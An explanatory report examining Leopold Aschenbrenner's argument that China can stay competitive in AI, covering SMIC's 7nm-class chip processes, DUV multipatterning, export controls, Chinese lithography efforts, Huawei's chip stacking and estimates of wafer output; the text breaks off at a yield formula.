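# Can China stay competitive in AI with 7nm chips, new electricity and stolen algorithms?

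## What is the argument that China can stay in the AI race?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their competition depends heavily on hardware. Companies train AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes them. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit China's access to chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Analysts disagree about how far these controls can hold China back.

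In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments that China could compete anyway. In his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human, by the end of the decade. He thought many Americans were complacent about China's chances. In the chapter on China, he summed up the country's path as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms."

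Aschenbrenner, who is from Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and worked for a philanthropic fund before starting his AI career (*Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, The Straits Times). At OpenAI he joined the Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly disclosing internal information (*Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*, IBTimes UK). He disputes the circumstances. According to an account in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), the dismissal followed a security memo he had shared with the company's board. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an early critique of the essay's assumptions, gives its publication date as 4 June.

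Later that year he launched a hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, which invested in chipmakers, power companies and other firms that would gain from an AI building boom. He has therefore had a financial interest in parts of his forecast since 2024. The fund grew to about $20 billion, then sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel in July 2026 after heavy losses, as CNA reported in *Citadel buys most of Situational's stock holdings after AI share rout*. By November it managed over $10 billion, including an estimated $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

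### Chips, compute and electricity

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of the same circuit. The factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and the yield is the share of dies that work well enough to sell. A process node, such as 7nm or 3nm, is a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors, though they no longer correspond to any measured length on the chip. One or more processor dies go into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Without enough HBM or packaging lines, a factory cannot turn all its good dies into finished chips.

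Analysts usually measure a factory's capacity in wafers per month, and they compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the rated performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Aschenbrenner estimated that one wafer yields roughly 35 H100s. At that rate, the 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents he expected the world to make in 2024 would take about 150,000 to 300,000 wafers.

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI models. During training, chips run large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that make it up, to improve its predictions. In the Situational Awareness chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much calculation to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. Developers also need compute for small experiments before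 a big run, for runs that fail, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. A country's total stock of chips is therefore a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Meta, for example, had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100 chips in its largest training clusters.

Installed capacity is the most power that plants can deliver at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW), while generation is the energy they deliver over a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a year as a share of what it would produce at full power throughout. A 1 GW plant with a capacity factor of 25% generates about 2.2 TWh a year, compared with 8.8 TWh for one running at full power all year. This matters for AI because a training cluster runs day and night. A 100 GW cluster would use 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of US generation when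 Aschenbrenner wrote. Supplying that energy from plants with a capacity factor of 25% would take 400 GW of installed capacity.

### Building enough compute

Aschenbrenner wrote that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, seemed to have shown that it could make 7nm chips. He accepted that going further would be hard without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer circuits and which China cannot buy, but he did not think China had to go further. Nvidia's A100 is a 7nm chip, and by the public estimates he used, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. He argued that most of the improvement in AI chips had come from designing them better for AI work, and he thought China was probably already stealing Nvidia's designs through the Taiwanese supply chain.

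Aschenbrenner then compares performance per dollar. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sold its Ascend 910B for about 120,000 yuan, or $17,000, and the chip performed about as well as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's H100 performed about three times as well and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. The H100 therefore offered 2.0 to 2.6 times as much performance per dollar, which Aschenbrenner gives as "~2-3x". These are selling prices, and Nvidia's include a very large profit margin, so they don't show how much SMIC spends to make a chip.

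A footnote in Situational Awareness estimates that making the processor dies accounted for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, or less than 20% with memory and packaging included. The chips in turn made up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. At the top of those ranges, manufacturing is 12% of the total cost, so tripling the cost of manufacturing each chip would make the data centre about 24% more expensive. Situational Awareness acknowledges that weaker chips bring other costs, because a developer needs more of them, more networking to connect them, and more power.

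He is less confident about quantity. He writes that observers were still debating SMIC's yield, and he calls the number of 7nm chips that China could produce "a critical open question". Huawei still depended on Western HBM, though the Chinese memory maker CXMT was said to be sending out samples of its own the following year. But China could import ordinary chips and use all its 7nm production for AI. He concludes that China has "a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production in a few years, a good deal weaker claim than the phrase "7nm is enough" suggests on its own.

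The next step moves the contest from chips to construction. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* Aschenbrenner extends past growth in training compute, roughly a tenfold increase every two years, to the end of the decade:

| Year | H100-equivalents in the largest cluster | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 0.01 GW |
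| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 0.1 GW |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

From these figures, which he called back-of-the-envelope, he concluded that power would limit the largest clusters sooner than chips would. Utilities had little spare power and committed what they had under long contracts, and a big nuclear plant takes a decade to build. He thought chips would be easier to supply because AI used less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced production. TSMC could make perhaps 400,000 advanced wafers a month. At 35 H100s per wafer, that is 168 million H100s a year, more than the 2030 cluster needs. He expected HBM and packaging to be tight in the near term but comparatively easy to expand.

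However, that calculation is based on TSMC's factories, and export controls bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Whether power matters more than chips for China depends on how much SMIC can make, which he left open.

If power is the limit, China's construction record becomes an advantage. Aschenbrenner writes that in ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the entire United States has, while American capacity stayed flat. He blames environmental review, permitting and regulation for the lack of American growth. His figure for China is for capacity, but his chapter on clusters gives a figure for American generation, which had grown barely 5% in a decade. The two figures can't be compared without conversion.

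He thought the United States could also power a 100 GW cluster, but he expected China to find building one much easier. The gas from one shale region around Pennsylvania could, by his estimate, generate close to 150 GW continuously, and 100 GW of gas plants would cost about $100 billion, with construction times of around two years. He thought the obstacles were rules and climate commitments that Americans had chosen and could drop.

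### Stealing the methods

A better training method can produce an equally good model with less compute, and Aschenbrenner treats this as equivalent to having a bigger cluster. He estimates that such improvements raise algorithmic efficiency by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. On that trend, a developer that kept its discoveries secret would have a tenfold advantage after two years and a hundredfold advantage after four.

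American laboratories had recently stopped publishing their best methods. He believed they were also working out how to get past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful internet text and larger training runs using existing methods stop producing gains. So he expected the American lead in methods to grow until it was worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He was projecting "a few years" ahead and did not claim to have measured such a gap in 2024. For comparison, he guessed that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold.

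By default, then, he thought America would stay comfortably ahead, but he worried that its laboratories would give the lead away. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* he writes that thousands of people had access to the most important algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He points to a Google engineer whom US prosecutors had charged with copying the company's AI files, and he repeats stories of researchers discussing their work at parties. Some of this is hard for an outsider to check, because the essay draws partly on what he calls "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. He predicted that without a rapid change, the key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest.

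Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese laboratories already had the tacit knowledge, or practical skill acquired by doing the work, that they would need to use a stolen recipe. Running a huge training job takes this skill, and the laboratories had already shown that they could train large models. They would lack the recipe itself, such as the structure of the model or the right balance between its size and its training data. He thought someone could explain that in an hour's call, and that Chinese engineers could add it to a system they already knew how to run.

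He also worried that China could steal a finished model's weights, which would let it run the model without training it. He thought stealing GPT-4 would help China little. But once a model could do AI research by itself, China could put copies of it to work on the next generation, however far behind it had been. He considered this an even more direct path for China than stealing algorithms, but he expected the threat later in the decade, and he thought the algorithmic secrets needed protection immediately.

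This argument assumes that the Chinese government wants to compete and can organise itself to do so. Aschenbrenner describes what will happen "if and when" the Communist Party grasps the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He allows that the government might be incompetent, or might over-regulate the industry because it sees AI as a threat to its rule, but he "wouldn't count on it".

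### Why the length of the lead matters

Aschenbrenner believed that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He also had a safety reason for caring about a gap of months. Once AI systems could do AI research, he expected an "intelligence explosion" that would compress many years of progress into about one. Developers might need to pause partway through, perhaps for six months, to check that they could still control their systems, or shift much of their compute from making models stronger to making them safe. He thought a country two years ahead would have time for this, but one only two months ahead would race on for fear of its rival.

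He put little faith in a treaty between equals because either side could gain a huge advantage by cheating for a few months. He preferred that the United States establish a clear lead, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for common rules. The lead helps safety only if the country that holds it is willing to use it to proceed cautiously, which he recommended but could not guarantee.

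### A formula for testing the argument

Aschenbrenner multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". Splitting physical compute into its parts gives a formula that can hold most of the evidence on China, for training runs of equal length:

**effective compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share of performance used × algorithmic efficiency**

The third term is needed because chips in a large cluster never reach their rated performance, since they wait for data from memory or from one another and some break down. Electricity limits the first term. The chapter on clusters in Situational Awareness cites an estimate of 1,400 watts per H100 once cooling, networking and storage are included, so 1 GW can run about 710,000 of them. The table above uses a rounder figure of 1,000 watts. Extra power adds no computing capacity once there is enough to run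 all the available chips.

Suppose an American developer trains a model on one million H100s. A Chinese developer whose chips each do a third as much work, roughly how an A100 compares with an H100, needs three million chips to match it with the same methods. If the American methods are also ten times as efficient, the Chinese developer needs thirty million. Copying the methods brings the number back to three million. On these assumptions, stealing methods helps China more than construction does, and Aschenbrenner says that a failure to protect algorithmic secrets is probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

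The formula is crude because its terms are not independent. Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, as *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* also cautions. A tenfold rise in effective compute also doesn't make a model ten times as good. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* roughly estimates the gain at one standard deviation on the scale of human test-takers, with big error bars.

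Aschenbrenner's case comes down to eight claims that evidence can support or undermine:

1. Chinese factories can make 7nm-class chips without EUV machines, at a tolerable yield.
2. Within a few years they can make enough of them, with the memory and packaging to match, for the largest training clusters.
3. These chips cost only two or three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and they work well enough together to train leading models.
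4. China can add electricity supply much faster than the United States, in usable generation as well as in installed capacity.
5. Power, more than chips, limits the largest clusters, in China as well as in America.
6. The unpublished methods of American laboratories are worth 10 to 100 times more compute.
7. Poor security lets China take the most important of those methods, by mid-2026 on his timetable.
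8. Chinese laboratories can put the stolen methods to use and match American models.

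## Can China make 7nm chips?

Yes, SMIC has sold 7nm-class chips since 2021 or 2022, and laboratories outside China have cut several of them open and measured the circuits. This confirms part of Aschenbrenner's first claim, that SMIC can make 7nm chips. The other part, that it does so at a tolerable yield, is much harder to check from outside. SMIC prints the chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). It still relies on imported machines, and members of the US Congress want to stop both the sale of new ones and the servicing of those it already has.

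### What the teardowns found

In a teardown, engineers take a chip out of a product, photograph its circuits and slice through it to examine the layers under an electron microscope. They measure the pitch of each kind of feature, which is the distance from one copy to the next. The main features are the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry current through a transistor), the gates that switch the current on and off, and the metal wires above them. From these measurements, analysts can usually tell which factory process made the chip and how densely it packs transistors.

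TechInsights, which sells chip analyses, found the first example of a SMIC 7nm chip in 2022, inside a Bitcoin mining machine. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* calls the chip the most advanced SMIC product the company had seen. The chip had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, and the first images suggested "a close copy" of TSMC's 7nm process. TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying its technology. A second TechInsights analysis, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, kept the 7nm label and reported similarities with TSMC's version.

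Some engineers doubted that SMIC's process was really 7nm. Jones (2022) pointed out in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* that its gates and second layer of wires had the same pitch as in TSMC's older 10nm process, and that its fins were further apart. A mining chip is also easy to make, since it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. TechInsights itself wrote only that the process "may be leading to" a true 7nm process with smaller logic and memory cells.

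Huawei's Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that went on sale in 2023, was a much harder test for SMIC. It puts general-purpose cores, graphics and fast memory on one die, and Huawei used it in its flagship phone. SMIC made it on a newer process, N+2, reportedly another close copy of TSMC's first 7nm generation (heise, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). The chip was still a step back for Huawei, because TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship processor on a 5nm process until export controls stopped this in late 2020.

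SMIC's third generation, N+3, appeared in Huawei's Kirin 9030 in late 2025. Neither company announced a node, and observers guessed at 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed from the chip's dimensions that N+3 was a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published detailed measurements in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), which compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7nm process that uses some EUV.

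| Feature | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the finest wires | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |

By this measurement, SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre and TSMC's N6 fits 107.7 million. So SMIC has matched N6's density without EUV, which TSMC uses for that process.

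Analysts can't tell from a teardown how many dies failed SMIC's tests, since they see only those that passed, or what the chip cost and how many were made. They measure its dimensions from a handful of cuts. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish layers that needed two rounds of patterning from layers that needed four, but the cross-sections didn't directly show which wavelength of light printed them. The evidence that SMIC used no EUV is that ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, has never shipped one to China.

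The evidence on volume is weak. Huawei claims to have shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If the figure is even roughly right, SMIC is mass-producing chips. But not all Huawei chips are made in China. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The Kirin phone chips are therefore better evidence of what SMIC can make than the Ascend 910C.

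### How DUV machines print such fine features

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory develops the coating, much like a photograph, then etches the pattern into the material beneath. Light blurs at very small scales, which limits how closely one exposure can print a set of lines:

**smallest pitch ≈ wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)**

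The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. (This is called immersion lithography; machines without the water are "dry".) The formula gives a limit of about 71 nm, but in practice factories stay near 80 nm. Several of N+3's middle wiring layers have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, wide enough to print with a single exposure. The fins and the finest wires have a pitch of about 32 nm, far below the limit.

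Factories reach it by multipatterning, which builds one fine layer out of several coarser steps. Ahmad and Wagner worked out the likely sequence for N+3's fins:

1. One exposure prints temporary lines with a pitch of 128 nm.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, then etches the film off every flat surface. Film remains only on the two side walls of each line.
3. It dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls now stand where there was one line, so the pitch is 64 nm.
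4. It etches this pattern into the layer below and uses the result as a new set of temporary lines. Repeating steps 2 and 3 halves the pitch again, to 32 nm.
5. Further exposures remove the pieces of line that the circuit doesn't need, and a last etch cuts the fins into the silicon.

The film's thickness sets the width of the final lines, and factories can control thickness far more finely than they can focus light. For the next two wire layers, with pitches of 38 and 40 nm, one doubling is enough. Another method divides a dense pattern between two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps of the first.

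Each added pass takes time because the wafer has to go back through machines for coating, etching, cleaning and inspection, and often through the lithography machine too, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers a month. Added passes also need accurate alignment. Lines formed from the side walls of other lines align themselves, but the cuts in step 5 and the vertical connections between layers must land on the right line. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align layers to better than 1.5 nm, while its best machines align them to less than 1 nm. An error of 1.5 nm is about 5% of the pitch of N+3's finest wires, and errors from several passes can add up. Those wires are somewhat uneven in the finished chip, alternating between roughly 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

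Each extra manufacturing step lowers yield because it can ruin some of the dies. If each one ruined 1% of the dies, twenty extra steps would ruin about 18%.

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. With the 0.33 aperture of ASML's standard EUV machines, the formula gives a limit near 20 nm, and about 30 nm is practical. One EUV exposure can therefore replace a sequence like the one above. But EUV isn't essential at 7nm. TSMC's first 7nm process didn't use it and entered mass production in 2018, as The Standard notes. SMIC followed this proven route three or four years later. TSMC has since moved to EUV, while SMIC has had to push DUV further.

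### Is N+3 a 7nm or a 5nm process?

Transistor density is the fairest way to compare processes, since manufacturers choose their own node names. Ahmad and Wagner use a standard measure that averages the area of two common circuit cells. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's N3P process, which Epoch AI puts at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, almost exactly twice the density of N+3.

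| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 107.7 | measured |
| SMIC N+3 | 113.4 | measured |
| SMIC N+4 | 137.8 | projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 163.6 | projected |
| TSMC N3P | about 224 | Epoch AI's figure |

N+3 is therefore 7nm-class in density. TechInsights found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's commercial 5nm processes. A week later, though, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as "approaching 5nm-class". Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7nm node but groups it with the planned N+4 as "5–7 nm-class".

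The labels differ partly because some of N+3's dimensions are much more advanced than others. Its finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, which have a 36 nm pitch and use a far newer process, 18A. But these wires only connect transistors within a single cell, and if designers can't fit enough wires to connect the cells to each other, they can't pack transistors as densely as the process allows. Intel's process also delivers power from the back of the chip, so it has less need for tightly spaced wires on the front.

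Density doesn't guarantee efficiency either. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind, so the gap overstates the weakness of SMIC's process.

### A second producer

In 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that China's second-largest contract chipmaker, Hua Hong, could also make 7nm chips. According to heise's account of the report, Hua Hong expected to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Huawei had helped set up the production line, and Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, planned to use it.

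Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. That would explain how a company with no record at 7nm reached it so quickly. No laboratory has yet published a teardown of a 7nm chip from Hua Hong, so the evidence on Hua Hong is weaker than on SMIC. But if the account is correct, 7nm production no longer depends on one company's engineers, and sanctions on SMIC alone would achieve less.

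### The machines and the controls on them

Both companies need foreign equipment. The immersion scanners on SMIC's 7nm lines are ASML's NXT:2000i class and Nikon's NSR-S631E, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Etching, deposition and inspection tools come largely from the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. In September 2026, Huawei presented its newest phone chip as free of American technology, but SMIC still makes such chips with ASML scanners and with American tools bought before October 2022, according to TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*.

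Governments have tightened the controls in stages. In 2019 the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, and the Dutch government began requiring licences to export some immersion DUV machines in 2023. The American rules were last substantively updated in December 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Those rules bar American companies from servicing tools in China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies may still service their own tools there, including machines they could no longer sell to China.

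Chinese factories bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 machines are probably running in the country, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The rules allowed many of these purchases, but American lawmakers say that Chinese companies have also used front companies and routed orders through third countries. Companies can also buy a tool for an older factory, which is often legal, and later move it to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes. The US trade blacklist names particular companies, and officials must judge each subsidiary separately, so a new affiliate can get equipment before officials have judged it.

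A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to close these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and put every facility of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC under the same restrictions. It would also extend the controls to repairs, spare parts and software updates. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, extendable by up to 90 days. After that, the US government could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

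The bill was not yet law at the end of November 2026. Its sponsors wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing that his government was working to stop it (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

The servicing ban would probably matter more than the sales ban. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the two memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. There is some evidence against this prediction, since SMIC brought N+3 into production after it had lost American servicing. Losing servicing for scanners may do more harm, though, because China has no proven substitute for them at 7nm. Critics of the bill argue that Chinese engineers,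 with nothing left to lose, would take the machines apart and copy them.

### Later SMIC processes

SMIC can still shrink its circuits somewhat with the machines it has. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process, in which each logic cell has four tracks for its finest wires instead of five and the gate pitch shrinks from 57 nm to 54 nm. Intel reached about that gate pitch without EUV. However, another wiring layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning instead of double. N+4 would fit about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, on a par with TSMC's 5nm process. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than the one from N+2 to N+3.

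For N+5, the analysts suggest moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would free space at the front and might give a density of about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC would have to learn to thin wafers and align features on both sides. The analysts inferred both designs, and SMIC has announced neither. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's AI chips will move to N+4 in late 2028, when TSMC should already be producing 1.6nm-class chips. Epoch AI also forecasts that TSMC will keep a twofold lead in density through 2030.

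### Chinese lithography machines

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use in July 2026. That does not show that the machines can make 7nm chips, because they might print adequately but align too poorly for quadruple patterning. heise puts the limit of Chinese lithography at the 28nm generation.

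Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, claimed in November that its machines had processed more than 10 million wafers on production lines and were running over 92% of the time, according to Global Times. These are dry machines, which can print only a chip's coarser layers, but using them could free more of the imported scanners for the fine layers.

EUV is much harder. Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with extremely smooth mirrors. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* draws on a late 2025 Reuters report to describe a secret prototype in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025, partly with components from used machines. It had produced EUV light but no working chips, and its mirrors were much worse than those the German company Zeiss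 makes for ASML. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Public reports show little change since then. In June 2026, NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?* still described the machine as under test and said it had produced no commercially viable chips. In October, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to the Russian-language report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

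The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source. The company says that 90% of the device's components are Chinese and that it will be ready for sale in three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that it performs far below what commercial production requires, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said he had yet to hear of anyone mass-producing chips with a DUV machine that China had announced a few years earlier. Epoch AI is a little less pessimistic and expects Chinese advanced lithography machines some time after 2030. Outside experts have underestimated this programme before: ASML's chief executive had said China would need "many, many years" to reach the stage of the Shenzhen prototype.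 But China still has a long way to go from generating EUV light to printing wafers reliably and continuously.

### Stacking two layers of logic

Huawei's other approach is to stack circuits vertically. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining their copper pads directly. Signals that would cross a long wire on a flat chip can take a short vertical path instead, which saves time and energy. Two layers also fit more transistors in the same footprint.

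Huawei first sold such a chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a folding phone in September 2026. The company says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip, and that its fast cores use 41% less power at equal performance. Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* repeats these figures, but TechRadar notes that nobody had independently verified them at launch.

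Physical evidence followed within weeks. A Chinese technology channel, Geekerwan, had a laboratory slice the chip, and the semiconductor researcher Kurnal published images of both dies. As Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* recounts, the stacking is real: the chip contains two bonded dies of just over 120 square millimetres each. The lower one holds mostly cache memory and input-output circuits, and most of the computing takes place in the upper one. (Qualcomm denies that its deal with Huawei concerns LogicFolding, in a statement that appears in Centrum.cz's *Qualcomm uzavřel licenční dohodu s Huawei, koupí si i její patenty*.)

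Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre for the new chip counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Counting both areas halves the density to 119 million, below the 155 million of the older flat chip. LogicFolding therefore does not reduce the number of wafers that SMIC must process for a given number of transistors. Huawei's counting also differs from the standard measure, which gives the older chip 113 million instead of 155 million. If the same ratio holds for the new chip, its 238 million is equivalent to about 174 million on the standard measure, less than TSMC achieves with one layer of N3P.

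The same problem affects Huawei's target of matching a 1.4nm process by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner apply Huawei's method to a stacked AMD chip due in 2026 and get 460 million transistors per square millimetre. They calculate 295 million for Huawei in 2031.

Export controls do little to stop China from making chips with two layers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies can freely import most of the tools for bonding and aligning wafers, and China has long experience in chip packaging. The restricted tools mainly etch and fill the vertical channels that carry power and signals through the silicon. Chips with three or more layers would need more of these channels.

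AI chips are also much harder to stack than phone chips. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat escapes less easily from a stack. AI dies are also several times larger, so more of them contain defects, and one bad die can ruin the pair. Huawei plans to gain experience with phone chips for several years before releasing its first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, in about 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked logic two years earlier, on TSMC's 1.6nm-class process.

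## How many AI chips can China produce?

Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are several times as powerful on average, so it will produce about 26 times as much computing power. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many AI chips it makes, so analysts estimate the numbers from anonymous sources, company accounts and the supply of parts.

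Memory was probably the main limit on China's AI chip output in 2025 and 2026. But analysts' estimates of how many 7nm-class wafers China processes differ by a factor of two or more, and if the lowest are right, dies were nearly as scarce as memory.

### How many wafers?

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gave one of the first detailed accounts of SMIC's 7nm production. Unnamed sources in industry and government told CSIS that SMIC was making 20,000 7nm wafers a month at one plant in Shanghai. They said it had enough lithography machines to make more, but too few American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. Other Chinese chipmakers had bought such tools after telling suppliers they would make only older types of chips. SMIC took over this equipment in late 2024 and early 2025, and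 aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

That September, SemiAnalysis published a more optimistic estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It put SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis called these figures conservative but did not show how it reached them.

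In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a much lower number, again from unnamed sources. China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7nm and 5nm and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Some of the sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. TrendForce doesn't give a period for these figures, but they are presumably monthly.

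The two figures differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, the number of wafers that SMIC's machines could process, while Nikkei's sources described output. A wafer spends months in the factory, so machines that SMIC installed in late 2025 would have added little to output by February. But Nikkei's figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's even though it covers the whole country, including Hua Hong and several firms linked to Huawei. If Nikkei's sources are right, SMIC fell far short of its 50,000 target and Chinese output hardly grew in a year.

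SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). That figure is an average across all its factories, most of which make older chips, so SMIC's accounts don't show how many AI chips China can produce.

### From a wafer to working dies

Defects land more or less at random across a wafer, and the simplest formula for yield is:

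**Y = exp(−A × D)**

A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is the expected number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none.

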